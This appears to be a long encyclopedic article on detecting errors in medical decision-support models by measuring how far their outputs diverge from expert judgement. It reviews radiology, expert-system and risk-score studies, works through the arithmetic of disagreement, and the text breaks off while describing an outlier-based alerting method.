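# Flagging the errors of decision-support models by their divergence from expert judgement

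## Background: decision-support models, expert judgement and flags

A decision-support model is software that advises a person on a consequential decision, such as a diagnosis, a loan or a hire, but leaves the decision to that person. Many such models provide no usable explanation of how they reached a given recommendation. One safeguard is to compare each output with an expert's actual or probable judgement of the same case, and to flag any that differ so that someone reviews them. Most research on this safeguard comes from medicine.

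*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial product that screens head CT scans (layered X-ray images) for bleeding inside the skull and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. If, for example, the product labels a scan as free of bleeding, five other models, trained separately for the same task, check the label by processing the same scan. If none of the five agrees, the check marks the label as deserving less confidence, and the suggested response is for the radiologist to set it aside and read the scan in the ordinary way.

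The product's "no bleeding" labels were right 98% of the time in a test population where 5% of patients had a bleed, and 93% of the time where 15% did. The remaining 2% and 7% were given to patients whose bleeds the product had missed. A radiologist cannot tell from these percentages whether a particular label is wrong.

### Advice without visible reasons

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, describes the advisory role. Supporting software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a clinician's decision, but its makers must not intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. The clinician should also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. The agency asks for a plain-language account of that basis, even if the software is complex or proprietary. Software that fails these tests is still legal to sell, but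 it counts as a medical device and is subject to the agency's device rules. Software that analyses medical images is a device regardless, so the head-CT product falls under those rules whatever its makers disclose.

*Opacity* is the user's inability to see why a model produced its output. One cause is complexity. A neural network computes its answer from millions of numerical weights, and reading them would not show a radiologist why it gave that answer. Even systems built from explicit rules can become hard to follow once the rules interact. Another cause is commercial secrecy. The maker of the head-CT product disclosed neither its architecture nor its training data. The hospital also has no technical access to the product's internals and receives only a yes-or-no label and a pointer to suspicious slices of the scan. Fang and colleagues point out that most established methods for estimating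 a model's uncertainty need the training data, the weights or the intermediate results.

One of the FDA's examples is a product that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, which its makers trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling states the product's purpose, intended users and overall performance. It does not adequately disclose which parts of the patient's record the product uses, gives no detail on whether the test cases were kept separate from the training cases, and does not name the variables that drove the recommendation. A clinician using the product therefore knows roughly how well it performs overall, but has almost no information about why it suggested an extra scan for a particular woman.

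Opacity matters more because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the available evidence contradicts it. The agency's guidance distinguishes errors of commission, where the clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. It says both are more likely in urgent situations because the clinician has less time to weigh other information.

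### Why good average accuracy does not settle the case at hand

A model's accuracy is an average, so it can be high even if the model works badly for some patients. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Framingham score, a widely used estimate of a person's risk of heart disease. Its overall accuracy is high, yet it may underestimate early arterial disease in some women. A doctor who knows only the overall accuracy cannot tell whether a particular patient belongs to a group for whom the score works badly.

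The doctor also cannot measure performance on the spot, because that requires the right answer, which nobody has yet for a new patient. *Trust me if you can*, a survey of models that predict how cancers respond to drugs, therefore separates two properties that people often confuse. Reliability is how much trust a single new prediction deserves, and interpretability is how well a person can understand the model's decisions. A flag addresses reliability, but whether it can make up for a lack of interpretability is disputed.

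An obvious way to flag a model's errors is to ask the model how sure it is, which sometimes works and sometimes fails badly. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) tested a large language model that predicted a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The model's average stated confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. Predictions with confidence of 75 or more contained fewer errors than the rest, but about a quarter of them were wrong.

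Part of a system can also be fairly accurate yet unable to detect its own errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026), one component was accurate and its uncertainty identified a fair share of its mistakes. Another component, which graded tumours, was right 74% of the time, but its uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. These tests used public image collections, not hospital patients. Still, they show that respectable accuracy is no evidence that a model's uncertainty will flag its errors, and that the uncertainty has to be tested separately.

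### Errors, divergences and flags

A case, *x*, might be one scan or one patient's record. The *primary model* is the model being checked, and *f(x)* is its output for the case. The truth about the case is *y*. *Expert judgement*, *e(x)*, is the assessment of the case by a qualified person or panel.

An *error* is an output that is wrong about the case, *f(x) ≠ y*, or unsafe to act on. The second condition covers treatment advice, where there may be no single right answer but many harmful ones. A *divergence* is a difference between the output and expert judgement, *f(x) ≠ e(x)*, whether someone has observed it or a method has predicted it. Experts can be wrong, so divergences and errors are not the same thing. But *y* is usually unknown when the decision is due, while a check can obtain or estimate *e(x)*. Divergence is therefore a proxy for error, and the value of the approach depends on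 how good a proxy it is.

An *error detector* is the rule or second model that decides which outputs to flag. A *flag* signals that an output needs review before anyone relies on it, and a flag on a correct output is a *false alarm*. In the head-CT case, the detector is the five extra models plus the rule that flags a "no bleeding" label when none of them agrees with it. How to handle a flagged output is a separate choice. The radiologist might look again with the model's answer still in view, or the hospital might discard the answer and hand the case to a person, which is called *deferral*.

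The literature applies the word "outlier" to different things. In general, an *outlier* is a case or an output that is rare compared with some reference set. Often the outlier is a case rather than an output. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines a data anomaly as an input outside the range of the model's training data, such as an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory value. A single such input can produce a confident wrong prediction. The paper distinguishes these anomalies from drift, a change in the patient population or in clinical practice that usually degrades a model's performance gradually.

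An ordinary case can also receive a strange output. Penicillin is a common prescription, and a penicillin allergy is a common entry in patients' files, but a recommendation of penicillin for a patient with that entry would be very rare in any hospital's records. Such a recommendation is a *conditional outlier*, an output or decision that is rare given the facts of the case, even if it is common overall. An anomaly has a low *p(x)*, while a conditional outlier has a low *p(output | x)*. A detector that measures only how unusual the patient is will miss the penicillin recommendation, and it will flag patients with rare conditions whom the primary model has handled well.

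### Where a check finds its expert judgement

The most direct source of expert judgement is an expert's assessment of the same case. A radiologist reads the scan, and someone compares the reading with the model's label. But this requires the expert to repeat the work that the model was meant to lighten. According to Fang and colleagues, hospitals that monitor radiology software do so mainly after the fact, by comparing outputs with labels that radiologists assign by hand, and the labour usually limits these comparisons to a small share of cases. A comparison made months later can reveal that a product is performing poorly, but it comes too late to help the patients whose scans were mislabelled.

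A hospital also holds a record of past expert decisions: what its clinicians ordered, prescribed or diagnosed, and for which patients. A statistical model of that record can estimate how often clinicians made a given decision in similar circumstances, and the detector can flag an output that would have been very unusual. This doesn't require an expert to review the new case first, but the record reflects clinicians' habits as well as their expertise.

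Alternatively, developers can train a second model to predict when an expert would disagree with the primary model. They collect cases that have both the primary model's output and an expert's judgement, and note where the two differ. The second model learns which features of a case tend to accompany disagreement. It then estimates the chance of disagreement on a new case before an expert has seen it. This method works only to the extent that future disagreements resemble past ones.

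Finally, other models can stand in for the experts, as the five extra models do for head CT. Myers and colleagues do something similar for risk scores. They compare the score's prediction for a patient with that of an alternative model derived from the same training data, and treat a large disagreement as a sign that the data cannot support a firm prediction for that patient. The method needs only summary statistics of the training data, so it can be used where privacy rules keep the patient records closed. No human judges the new case, so calling the result a divergence from expert judgement assumes that the other models disagree with the model being checked in roughly the cases where an expert would.

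### Origins in the testing of expert systems

Comparing a machine's advice with a specialist's predates modern machine learning. It began with expert systems, programs that encode the knowledge of human specialists, typically as if-then rules. *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) surveys how developers tested these systems. It distinguishes verification, which checks that a system is built correctly, from validation, which checks that it is the right system to build and concentrates on the quality of its decisions. Developers mostly validated systems with test cases. They ran the system on cases that an expert had already solved, or gave new cases to both the expert and the system, and compared the answers.

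The method assumes that when the system and the expert disagree, the system is wrong. This assumption failed for a personnel selection system that one of the two authors had helped to develop. In some of the test cases, the earlier human decision turned out to be wrong because the expert had missed or misread something. A subtler difficulty arises when the expert's decision helps cause the outcome. If a bank's expert predicts that a company will do badly and the bank withdraws its support, the company's later troubles are poor evidence that the expert was right.

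O'Keefe and O'Leary called scores such as "90% correct" meaningless because they depend on which cases the testers choose. In their example of a system that predicts bankruptcy, 95 to 98% of firms survive any given year, so the system could classify 90 to 95% of all firms correctly while finding no more than a quarter to a half of those that fail. If 40 of 1,000 firms fail, a program that labels every firm sound scores 96% without finding any of the failures. The same arithmetic applies to a head-CT model in a clinic where few patients have a bleed.

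For many systems they preferred a blinded comparison, in which outside experts judge human and machine answers without knowing which is which. Blinding mattered because some evaluators marked an answer down, or expected the impossible of it, once they knew it came from a computer. MYCIN, a system that diagnosed infections and recommended treatment, was tested this way. MYCIN and nine human experts each analysed ten cases, and eight evaluators rated each of the hundred answers as equivalent to what they would have done, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. MYCIN's ratings were reasonably close to those of the specialists at Stanford, where it was built. This design doesn't treat the human answer as correct by definition, so evaluators can mark it down too.

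All of these comparisons test a system as a whole, usually before anyone depends on it. *Detection Of Errors In The Inference Engine* (Schaffer, 2010), a patent application from the Dutch company Philips, extends the comparison to daily use. It considers a clinical system in which a board of medical experts writes the rules and programmers write the software. The board may write an unsound rule, or the programmers may miscode a sound one. A miscoded rule is especially hard to catch because the board reviews the rules but not the code, and the programmers may not recognise a medically absurd result.

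The proposed remedy is a detector that automatically monitors the system's recommendations for what the application calls outlier cases. These need not be statistically rare. A case qualifies if the physician did not follow the recommendation, or if the physician followed it and the patient did poorly. Overridden recommendations count whatever the outcome, partly because physicians may be reluctant to record a bad result after departing from the recommendation, and hospitals worried about malpractice claims may not record it either. A database stores the recommendation, the actual treatment, the outcome and any comment from the physician. At each revision, typically every six months or a year, the board receives a report on the stored cases, can interview the physicians involved, and decides which cases expose a bad rule or a coding mistake. The developers then test the revised system on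 the old outliers before releasing it.

Schaffer deliberately made the criterion overinclusive, but it still misses cases in which a physician followed an unsound recommendation and the patient happened to survive well. He expected it more often to catch cases in which nothing was wrong with the system, such as a physician's override of good advice, and he left the board to sort these out. Even an override of sound advice could expose a kind of fault. A reasonable physician might think an unexplained instruction to cool a patient's body dangerous, but be persuaded if the system also gave the reason (to limit swelling after a spinal injury) and a citation. The application treats the unexplained instruction as a flaw in the system. The application describes a design and gives no figures on how many faults the method would find or how many cases the board would have to read for each one. The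 design repairs the system for later patients but does not warn the physician who is deciding about the present one.

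## When a disagreement with an expert means the model is wrong

Schaffer's design sends overridden recommendations to a medical board because an override alone does not show whether the physician or the system was wrong. A check that has to work case by case usually has no board to consult. It relies instead on the argument that experts are usually right about such cases, so correct outputs seldom diverge from their conclusions, and divergence is therefore evidence of an error.

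A divergence from the expert's answer is evidence of an error if wrong outputs diverge more often than right ones. Even then, the output may be more likely right than wrong. On a yes/no question, a correct output can differ from the expert's answer only if the expert is wrong, so correct outputs rarely diverge when the expert is accurate. On questions with several acceptable answers, such as how to treat a patient, two correct answers can differ, so the expert's accuracy alone doesn't show that correct outputs rarely diverge.

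### The arithmetic of a yes/no question

Suppose that an expert is right 90% of the time, a model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the model is wrong 50 times, and the expert is right in 45 of those cases. The expert is also wrong in 95 of the 950 cases that the model gets right. The two therefore disagree in 140 cases, or 14%, and the model is wrong in 45 of the 140, or 32%.

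The disagreement raises the probability of a model error from 5% to 32%, but the expert is still about twice as likely as the model to be wrong. Agreement is more informative, since only 5 of the 860 cases in which the two agree are wrong. A check that flagged every disagreement would catch 45 of the model's 50 errors and raise 95 false alarms.

If *m* is the model's accuracy and *a* the expert's, the share of disagreements in which the model is wrong is (1 − *m*)*a* / [(1 − *m*)*a* + *m*(1 − *a*)]. With the expert fixed at 90%, it falls quickly as the model improves:

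| Model's accuracy | Cases with a disagreement | Disagreements in which the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% |
| 99% | 11% | 8% |

As a model's error rate approaches zero, its rate of disagreement with the expert levels off at the expert's own error rate, and nearly all the remaining disagreements are the expert's mistakes.

The model is wrong in half of the disagreements when it and the expert are equally accurate, even if their errors are not independent. On a yes/no question, a case that both get wrong counts as an agreement, so whichever of the two makes more errors in total is wrong in most of the disagreements. Independence does affect how many errors the check misses. If 25 of the model's 50 errors fall on cases that the expert also gets wrong, the check catches only half of the model's errors, and the share of wrong answers among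 the agreed cases is 2.8%, compared with 0.6% if the errors were independent.

Models and experts tend to make errors on the same cases. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products that detect bleeding in the skull on 3,902 head CT scans from a Stockholm hospital. They compared the results with two readings of each scan, one by the on-call radiologist (usually a trainee) and one by a certified radiologist a few days later. The best product missed 17 of the 176 confirmed bleeds (10%), but 7 of the 24 that the on-call radiologist had missed (29%). If the errors were independent, it would have missed about two of those 24. Another product missed 36% of all bleeds and 21 of the same 24. Bleeds that are hard for a radiologist to see seem to be hard for the software to detect.

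How often models and experts make the same errors varies between tasks. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* tested software that looks for blood clots in lung scans. The software missed 7 clots, radiologists working alone missed 17, and radiologists working with the software missed 2, so the software and the radiologists probably missed mostly different clots.

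### How often the experts are right

*RADAR* (2026), which introduces a test set of corrected radiology reports, puts the rate of discrepancies at about 3–5% in routine readings and higher in emergency departments. These rates combine many kinds of readers. In the Stockholm comparison, the on-call radiologists found 86% of the bleeds and the certified radiologists found 95%, so a disagreement with a certified radiologist was better evidence that the software was wrong than a disagreement with an on-call radiologist.

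Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists reviewed X-ray reports written by an AI system and by their colleagues, and found critical errors in both. More than one reviewer agreed on a correction in only 15% of the human reports and 20% of the AI ones. The three most senior radiologists then re-examined every case that any reviewer had marked as critical. Their majority verdicts reduced the share of AI reports with a critical error from 4.6% to 3.1%, which means the panel did not uphold about a third of the apparent critical errors.

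Sometimes the expert concludes that the model was right. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes a system from the 1980s that advised on root disorders in apple trees. A plant pathologist with ten years of consulting experience supplied the links and probabilities for its network of about 30 variables. He then wrote eight orchard scenarios to test it. In some typical scenarios, he valued a fungicide treatment much more highly than the system did. After going through its reasoning in detail, he accepted that the system was right and revised his intuition.

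Henrion's explanation is that people judge uncertainty poorly when they have to reason beyond direct experience. The pathologist's individual estimates may have been sound even though he combined them badly in his head. The network combined them using the rules of probability. No orchard outcomes confirmed the verdict, so the only evidence for it is that one expert changed his mind. He also had to be able to follow the network's reasoning to do so, which an opaque model would not have allowed.

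On some tasks, models have caught up with experts or overtaken them. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and biopsies or two years of follow-up confirmed that the other women did not have cancer, so the diagnoses did not depend on anyone's reading of the mammograms. The researchers scored the radiologists and the software on how reliably they ranked a woman with cancer above a woman without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software alone scored 0.93, junior trainees 0.84, senior trainees 0.85 and consultants 0.90. The software's lead over the junior trainees was statistically significant, but its lead over the consultants was not (P = 0.21), although it is described as significant at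 one point in the paper's text.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compared fracture-detection software with radiologists who could consult it when they wished. The software alone was right in 94.1% of cases and the radiologists in 93.4%. They disagreed in 144 cases, and the software was wrong in 68 of them, slightly less than half. Anyone who treated the radiologists' answers as the truth would therefore have counted 76 correct answers from the software as errors.

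### Who was wrong when researchers checked

Several teams have compared a model's output with an expert's reading of the same scan and then investigated the disagreements. Their results range from the experts being right in almost every disagreement to the models being right in almost every one.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the output of an FDA-cleared product with the signed reports for 650 consecutive chest scans that the product had processed in routine use at a Boston hospital. The comparison covered the number, position, type and size of lung nodules, small growths that may be early cancers. The output and the report differed in some respect in 546 scans (84%). A chest radiologist with 21 years of experience reviewed the differences and sided with the report in all but two scans.

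Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*. They ran clot-detection software on 1,534 heart scans that radiologists had already reported without AI. A language-processing tool searched the reports for mentions of a clot, and its findings conflicted with the software's in 17 cases. Two reviewers who knew neither answer re-read those scans. The radiologist missed a real clot in ten cases, and the software raised a false alarm in five. In the other two, the report mentioned the clot but the language tool overlooked it.

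The radiologists in Brin and colleagues' study were cardiothoracic specialists, but the doctors who ordered the scans had asked about the heart. The clots the reports missed were all in the smaller branches of the lung arteries, and the scans were timed to show other vessels. A report that doesn't mention a clot may mean only that nobody looked for one, so treating it as an expert's judgement that there was no clot gives it too much weight.

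The number of disagreements also depends on how a study defines them. The lung-nodule comparison counted a scan as discordant if the output and the report differed in any one of several features, so even a good product would have had many chances to disagree with the report. The study classed 340 of the 546 scans as seriously discordant because they involved nodules that could affect a patient's care, which it defined as generally 6 mm or larger. But two of its published examples of this class are missed nodules of 2 mm and 4 mm.

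*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* compared software's readings of head CT scans taken after injury with the final reports, and *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the software. The table below adds these two studies to those already described. Its entry for Brin and colleagues excludes the two reports that the language tool misread.

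| Comparison | Disagreements | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, signed reports (Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues) | 546 | 544 (99.6%) |
| Bleeding after head injury, final reports (*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*) | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Children's fractures, majority of radiologists (*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*) | 86 | 76 (88%) |
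| Trauma X-rays, radiologists with AI (*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*) | 144 | 68 (47%) |
| Mammograms, consultants (Goh and colleagues) | 319 | 145 (45%) |
| Mammograms, junior trainees (Goh and colleagues) | 838 | 278 (33%) |
| Lung clots on heart scans, original reports (Brin and colleagues) | 15 | 5 (33%) |

The two mammography rows involve the same software and the same 500 women, and differ only in who read the mammograms. Disagreement with a consultant was noticeably stronger evidence that the software was wrong than disagreement with a junior trainee.

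A disagreement is even stronger evidence that the model is wrong when the experts agree with one another. The fracture study involved children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. Radiologists were right in 50 of the 60 cases where five or six of them contradicted the software, and in all 26 cases where seven did.

The direction of a disagreement can matter as much as who the expert is. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared software with routine reports on 495 scans. The software missed 8 scans with bleeding and raised 46 false alarms, while the reports missed 16 and raised 11. If none of these errors coincided, the software was wrong in 46 of the 62 cases where it alone reported a bleed (74%), but in only 8 of the 19 where the report alone did (42%). A hospital that treated both kinds of disagreement alike would flag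 too many of the software's negative results or too few of its positive ones.

Where the expert is often the one who is wrong, the same comparison can help catch the expert's errors. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* reports a trial in which software acted as an additional reader for 10,333 patients in routine care. Together, the software and radiologists found 51 liver lesions that earlier readings had missed, 15 of them malignant, and the radiologists amended 37 reports as a result.

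### Correct outputs that diverge anyway

A student's clinical skills are not simply right or wrong, so two reasonable scores can differ. *Can artificial intelligence outperform experts in assessing clinical skills?* (Wang and Wang, 2026) compared AI scores with those of clinical experts for 60 student performances at two competitions in China. The experts did not know their scores were being compared with an AI's. A panel of three senior specialists, working with engineers and video recordings, then examined every gap of more than 30 points out of 100.

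Two of the three gaps, of 70 and 32 points, arose when students took a patient's history by speaking to a simulated patient. The engineers traced both to faulty voice capture, which had probably left the AI with an incomplete transcript. Both scores were wrong, but retraining the scoring model would not have fixed the recording fault. The third gap, of 44 points, arose when a student performed chest compressions with bent arms. The AI gave no credit for the compressions because the elbow angle failed the technical standard, whereas the experts gave partial credit for the attempt. Wang and Wang side with the experts, but the AI had applied the written standard literally, and an examiner who cared only about correct technique might have preferred its score.

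Smaller gaps were often systematic. Experts scored history-taking about 8 points higher than the AI on average, so a low flagging threshold would have picked up many differences in strictness. In a test of inserting a breathing tube, the AI measured the tube's depth with sensors, while the doctors judged it by eye. Their scores agreed closely, but where they differed, the AI's measurement of depth was better.

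Diagnoses raise a similar difficulty because a doctor may consider several possibilities at once. *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that lists a main diagnosis and some alternatives for a photograph of a skin condition. Many such systems overwrite the AI's report when a physician corrects it, which destroys the evidence of a disagreement. The researchers instead saved an unchangeable copy of the report before the physician edited it. Their results cover 21 cases, although the paper's introduction mentions 19 complete pairs.

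The AI and the physician gave the same main diagnosis in 15 of the 21 cases. In five others, the main diagnosis of one was among the other's alternatives. Agreement was 100% by the loosest measure, which requires only that one diagnosis appear in both lists. That measure is too loose for detecting errors, because an AI that ranked a harmless rash first and a cancer last would "agree" with a physician who did the opposite. Agreement on the main diagnosis also varied between the two physicians. One kept the AI's main diagnosis in 13 of 16 cases and the other in 2 of 5.

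Experts can also disagree with one another. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that sorts mouth lesions into green, yellow and red by risk. Screening staff in eastern Taiwan photographed 602 people, and three specialists reviewed 4,283 usable images. The specialists initially disagreed about 112 lesions and settled these at a meeting. For these lesions, whether the AI diverged from expert judgement would have depended on which specialist it was compared with.

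After the meeting, the specialists confirmed 12 of the AI's 68 red flags as high-risk. They also identified four high-risk lesions that the AI had not marked red. It had missed two entirely and placed the other two in a lower category. Most people did not have a biopsy, so the specialists' consensus was the only standard of truth. Every divergence from it therefore counted as an AI error by definition, and the study could not have found a case in which the specialists were wrong.

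### Experts who know something the model does not

An expert who is less accurate than a model overall may still have information that the model lacks, so lower accuracy alone isn't a reason to ignore the expert. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. An outcome *Y* is the sum of a recorded fact *X*, an unrecorded fact *U* and some noise. An algorithm sees only *X* but uses it precisely. The expert sees both facts but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be much more accurate, yet the expert's prediction contains information about *U* that no algorithm trained on *X* could supply.

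Their method, ExpertTest, tests for such clues in real decisions. The hypothesis is that the expert's prediction *Ŷ* adds no information about the outcome *Y* once the recorded facts *X* are known, written *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*. The analyst pairs cases whose recorded facts are identical or nearly so, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. Repeating this many times produces many shuffled data sets. If the expert uses only the recorded facts, the swaps should make no systematic difference, so if the real predictions are more accurate than almost all of the shuffled ones, the expert must be using something else.

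The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission after being sent home. By that measure, doctors were right 55% of the time, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time.

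Those figures make the score look better than it is. The doctors were deliberately cautious and admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome, whereas the more accurate rule would have admitted only 73% of them. Many of the apparent disagreements therefore reflect the doctors' preference for admitting patients unnecessarily over sending home someone at risk. A lower cut-off, admitting everyone with a score above 1, would have caught 98% of the patients who had an adverse outcome and been right 60% of the time, still slightly more often than the doctors.

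Even so, the doctors could tell apart patients who were identical on the nine facts the score uses. Among 1,000 pairs of such patients, there were 44 in which the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. In 42 of the 44, they had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome, a result very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The doctors' extra information plausibly included whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about but the score leaves out.

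A doctor's disagreement with the score can therefore deserve attention even though the score is more accurate. The test shows only that the doctors as a group add information, so a hospital cannot use it to identify which disagreements are informative. The test also assumes that the decision to admit a patient does not affect the outcome, but admission makes urgent treatment possible, and urgent treatment counts as an adverse outcome. At these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

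Missing information can also explain some of a model's clear errors. Janoudi, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Intelligence for Clinical Discovery in Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy*, trained models to predict dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy from the records of two earlier studies. They then selected the women for whom a model had been over 90% confident and wrong, and two of the researchers read each history. The two judged 10 of 13 cases in one study and 32 of 98 in the other to be potential novelties, meaning that an unrecorded drug, illness or mechanism might explain the unexpected outcome. A method that looked only for unusual patients found a much smaller share of potential novelties, 3 of 19 cases and 4 of 172 respectively.

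These studies compared the model's outputs with recorded outcomes, so the mismatches were errors. The expert had to decide whether an error pointed to a defect in the model or to something new about the disease. The evidence that errors can point to something new is preliminary, because the reviewers judged only the potential for discovery and confirmed none. The model in the larger study also performed poorly, identifying only 8% of the women who developed a disorder in the validation data. A model that predicts "no disorder" for almost everyone will be wrong with high confidence about many unremarkable patients.

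### Experts who agree and are wrong

Because a single expert may be mistaken, a natural response is to treat a divergence as evidence of model error only where experts would agree with one another. Organisations seldom have the data to check for agreement, because usually only one expert assesses each case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate agreement from such records and applies it to a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports need a home visit.

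The method trains a model to predict the call workers' decisions. If the model predicts a decision with, say, at least 95% probability, workers have probably been consistent about similar cases. But one person may have handled all the similar calls, perhaps because of a regular night shift. The method therefore calculates how much each prediction would change if a given worker's past decisions counted slightly more. It treats the experts as consistent on a case only if the prediction does not depend on one worker or a few.

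At the hotline, an expert and a model can also disagree without either being wrong. Existing risk models predict whether the authorities will eventually remove a child from the home, while call workers decide whether the child is at risk. A visit may help a family even when removal is unlikely. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that workers consistently treated as high-risk but that models trained on removals did not. In such a case, a low score may correctly predict that removal is unlikely but be a poor guide to whether anyone should visit.

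The approach assumes that experts are correct when they are consistent, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that this assumption cannot be tested using the records. If every worker shares the same prejudice about a neighbourhood, their decisions will look the same as decisions based on shared expertise. A check built on those decisions would flag the model's fair predictions as errors and miss the predictions that repeated the prejudice.

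The method would screen out a bias held by only one or two workers, because it fails the test of influence. It would also screen out a widespread bias that only sways some decisions, because it counts workers as consistent only when they decide nearly all cases of a kind the same way. The danger is greatest for a near-automatic rule that everyone follows. The researchers suggest comparing how the resulting model treats different demographic groups, but the presence or absence of a gap cannot settle whether the model is biased. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether the experts' agreement reflects knowledge.

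### When the expert has already seen the answer

All of this assumes that the expert reached a judgement independently. In routine use, the expert often sees the model's answer first and may drift towards it, a form of automation bias, so the comparison no longer measures agreement with an independent judgement. In *RadMatch* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding errors in radiology reports, radiologists saw each of the tool's decisions before confirming or correcting it. They kept 75 of its 100 findings of a significant error. The paper presents this as the rate at which radiologists upheld the tool's findings on review, not as agreement with an unaided reading.

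In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the expert working alone disagrees with the model in 45 cases where the model is wrong and 95 where it is right. Suppose that, after seeing the model's answer, the expert switches to it in a fifth of the 45 cases and four-fifths of the 95. That leaves 36 disagreements in which the model is wrong and 19 in which it is right. The model is then wrong in 65% of disagreements instead of 32%, although its accuracy has not changed. The number of model errors that the expert agrees with rises from 5 to 14.

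If the expert gave way less selectively, conceding half of the disagreements in which the model was right and half of those in which it was wrong, the model would still be wrong in 32% of the remaining disagreements, but 27 or 28 of its 50 errors would be hidden. Comparing a model with experts who have seen its output therefore tends to understate how often it would differ from an independent expert, and can raise the apparent share of disagreements caused by model errors or leave it unchanged.

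The lung-nodule study is open to this problem because the radiologists had full access to the product's output when they wrote their reports. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues note that this could have inflated agreement, but argue that with 84% of scans discordant, many of the radiologists probably did not rely on the product. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the adjudicator, who saw both the output and the colleague's signed report and had no independent test, such as a biopsy, to settle the disagreement. The specialists in the mouth-lesion study and the physicians in the skin study also saw the AI's answer first. The disagreement counts in the mammography study fit the readers' accuracy in the AI-assisted session, so they too come from readers who had seen the output.

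Seeing the same model output can also make experts agree more with one another. In the study of children's fractures, a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination when they had AI assistance. Some of that gain may reflect better readings. But if the same output influenced several experts, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of experts who judged independently.

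Brin and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using reports written without AI and reviewers who knew neither answer. Like the Stockholm team, however, they did not re-examine scans that the software and the radiologists had both called negative. This saves a lot of work, but it hides shared misses and makes both the software and the radiologists look more accurate than they are. In the trauma study, the software's 68 errors and the radiologists' 76 add up to exactly the 144 disagreements, so the figures include no case that both got wrong. Given how often misses coincided in Stockholm, that would be surprising if someone had independently rechecked the agreed cases. A hospital that wants to estimate how many errors its comparison misses has to re-read a random sample of the cases where the software and the radiologists agreed.

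## Scoring outputs against the pattern of past expert decisions

A hospital's record of past decisions lets a detector check a new case without waiting for an expert's assessment. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) used such a record to look for conditional outliers (decisions that are rare given the patient's condition) in the care of patients recovering from heart surgery. They hypothesised that orders that depart from past care are wrong often enough to justify an alert.

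Most hospital alerts, such as drug allergy warnings, come from rules that experts have to write. A rule catches only the kind of error that someone anticipated. Hauskrecht and colleagues wanted to add alerts that did not need hand-written rules and could cover hundreds of drugs and laboratory tests.

### From a patient's record to an alert score

The method first divides each patient's record into days. At 8 a.m. each day, it summarizes everything recorded so far as the patient's state, *x*. Each action that clinicians might order over the next 24 hours is a yes/no variable, *y*, such as whether the patient received heparin (a drug that prevents blood clots) or whether the patient had a platelet count. The records of 4,486 patients at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area yielded 51,492 of these daily states.

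A patient's summary must have the same form on day two as on day twenty, so the researchers converted each history into a fixed list of 9,282 features. For a blood test, the features include the latest value, the change since the previous one, and the highest and lowest values so far. For a drug, they include whether the patient is taking it now and how long ago a clinician first ordered it.

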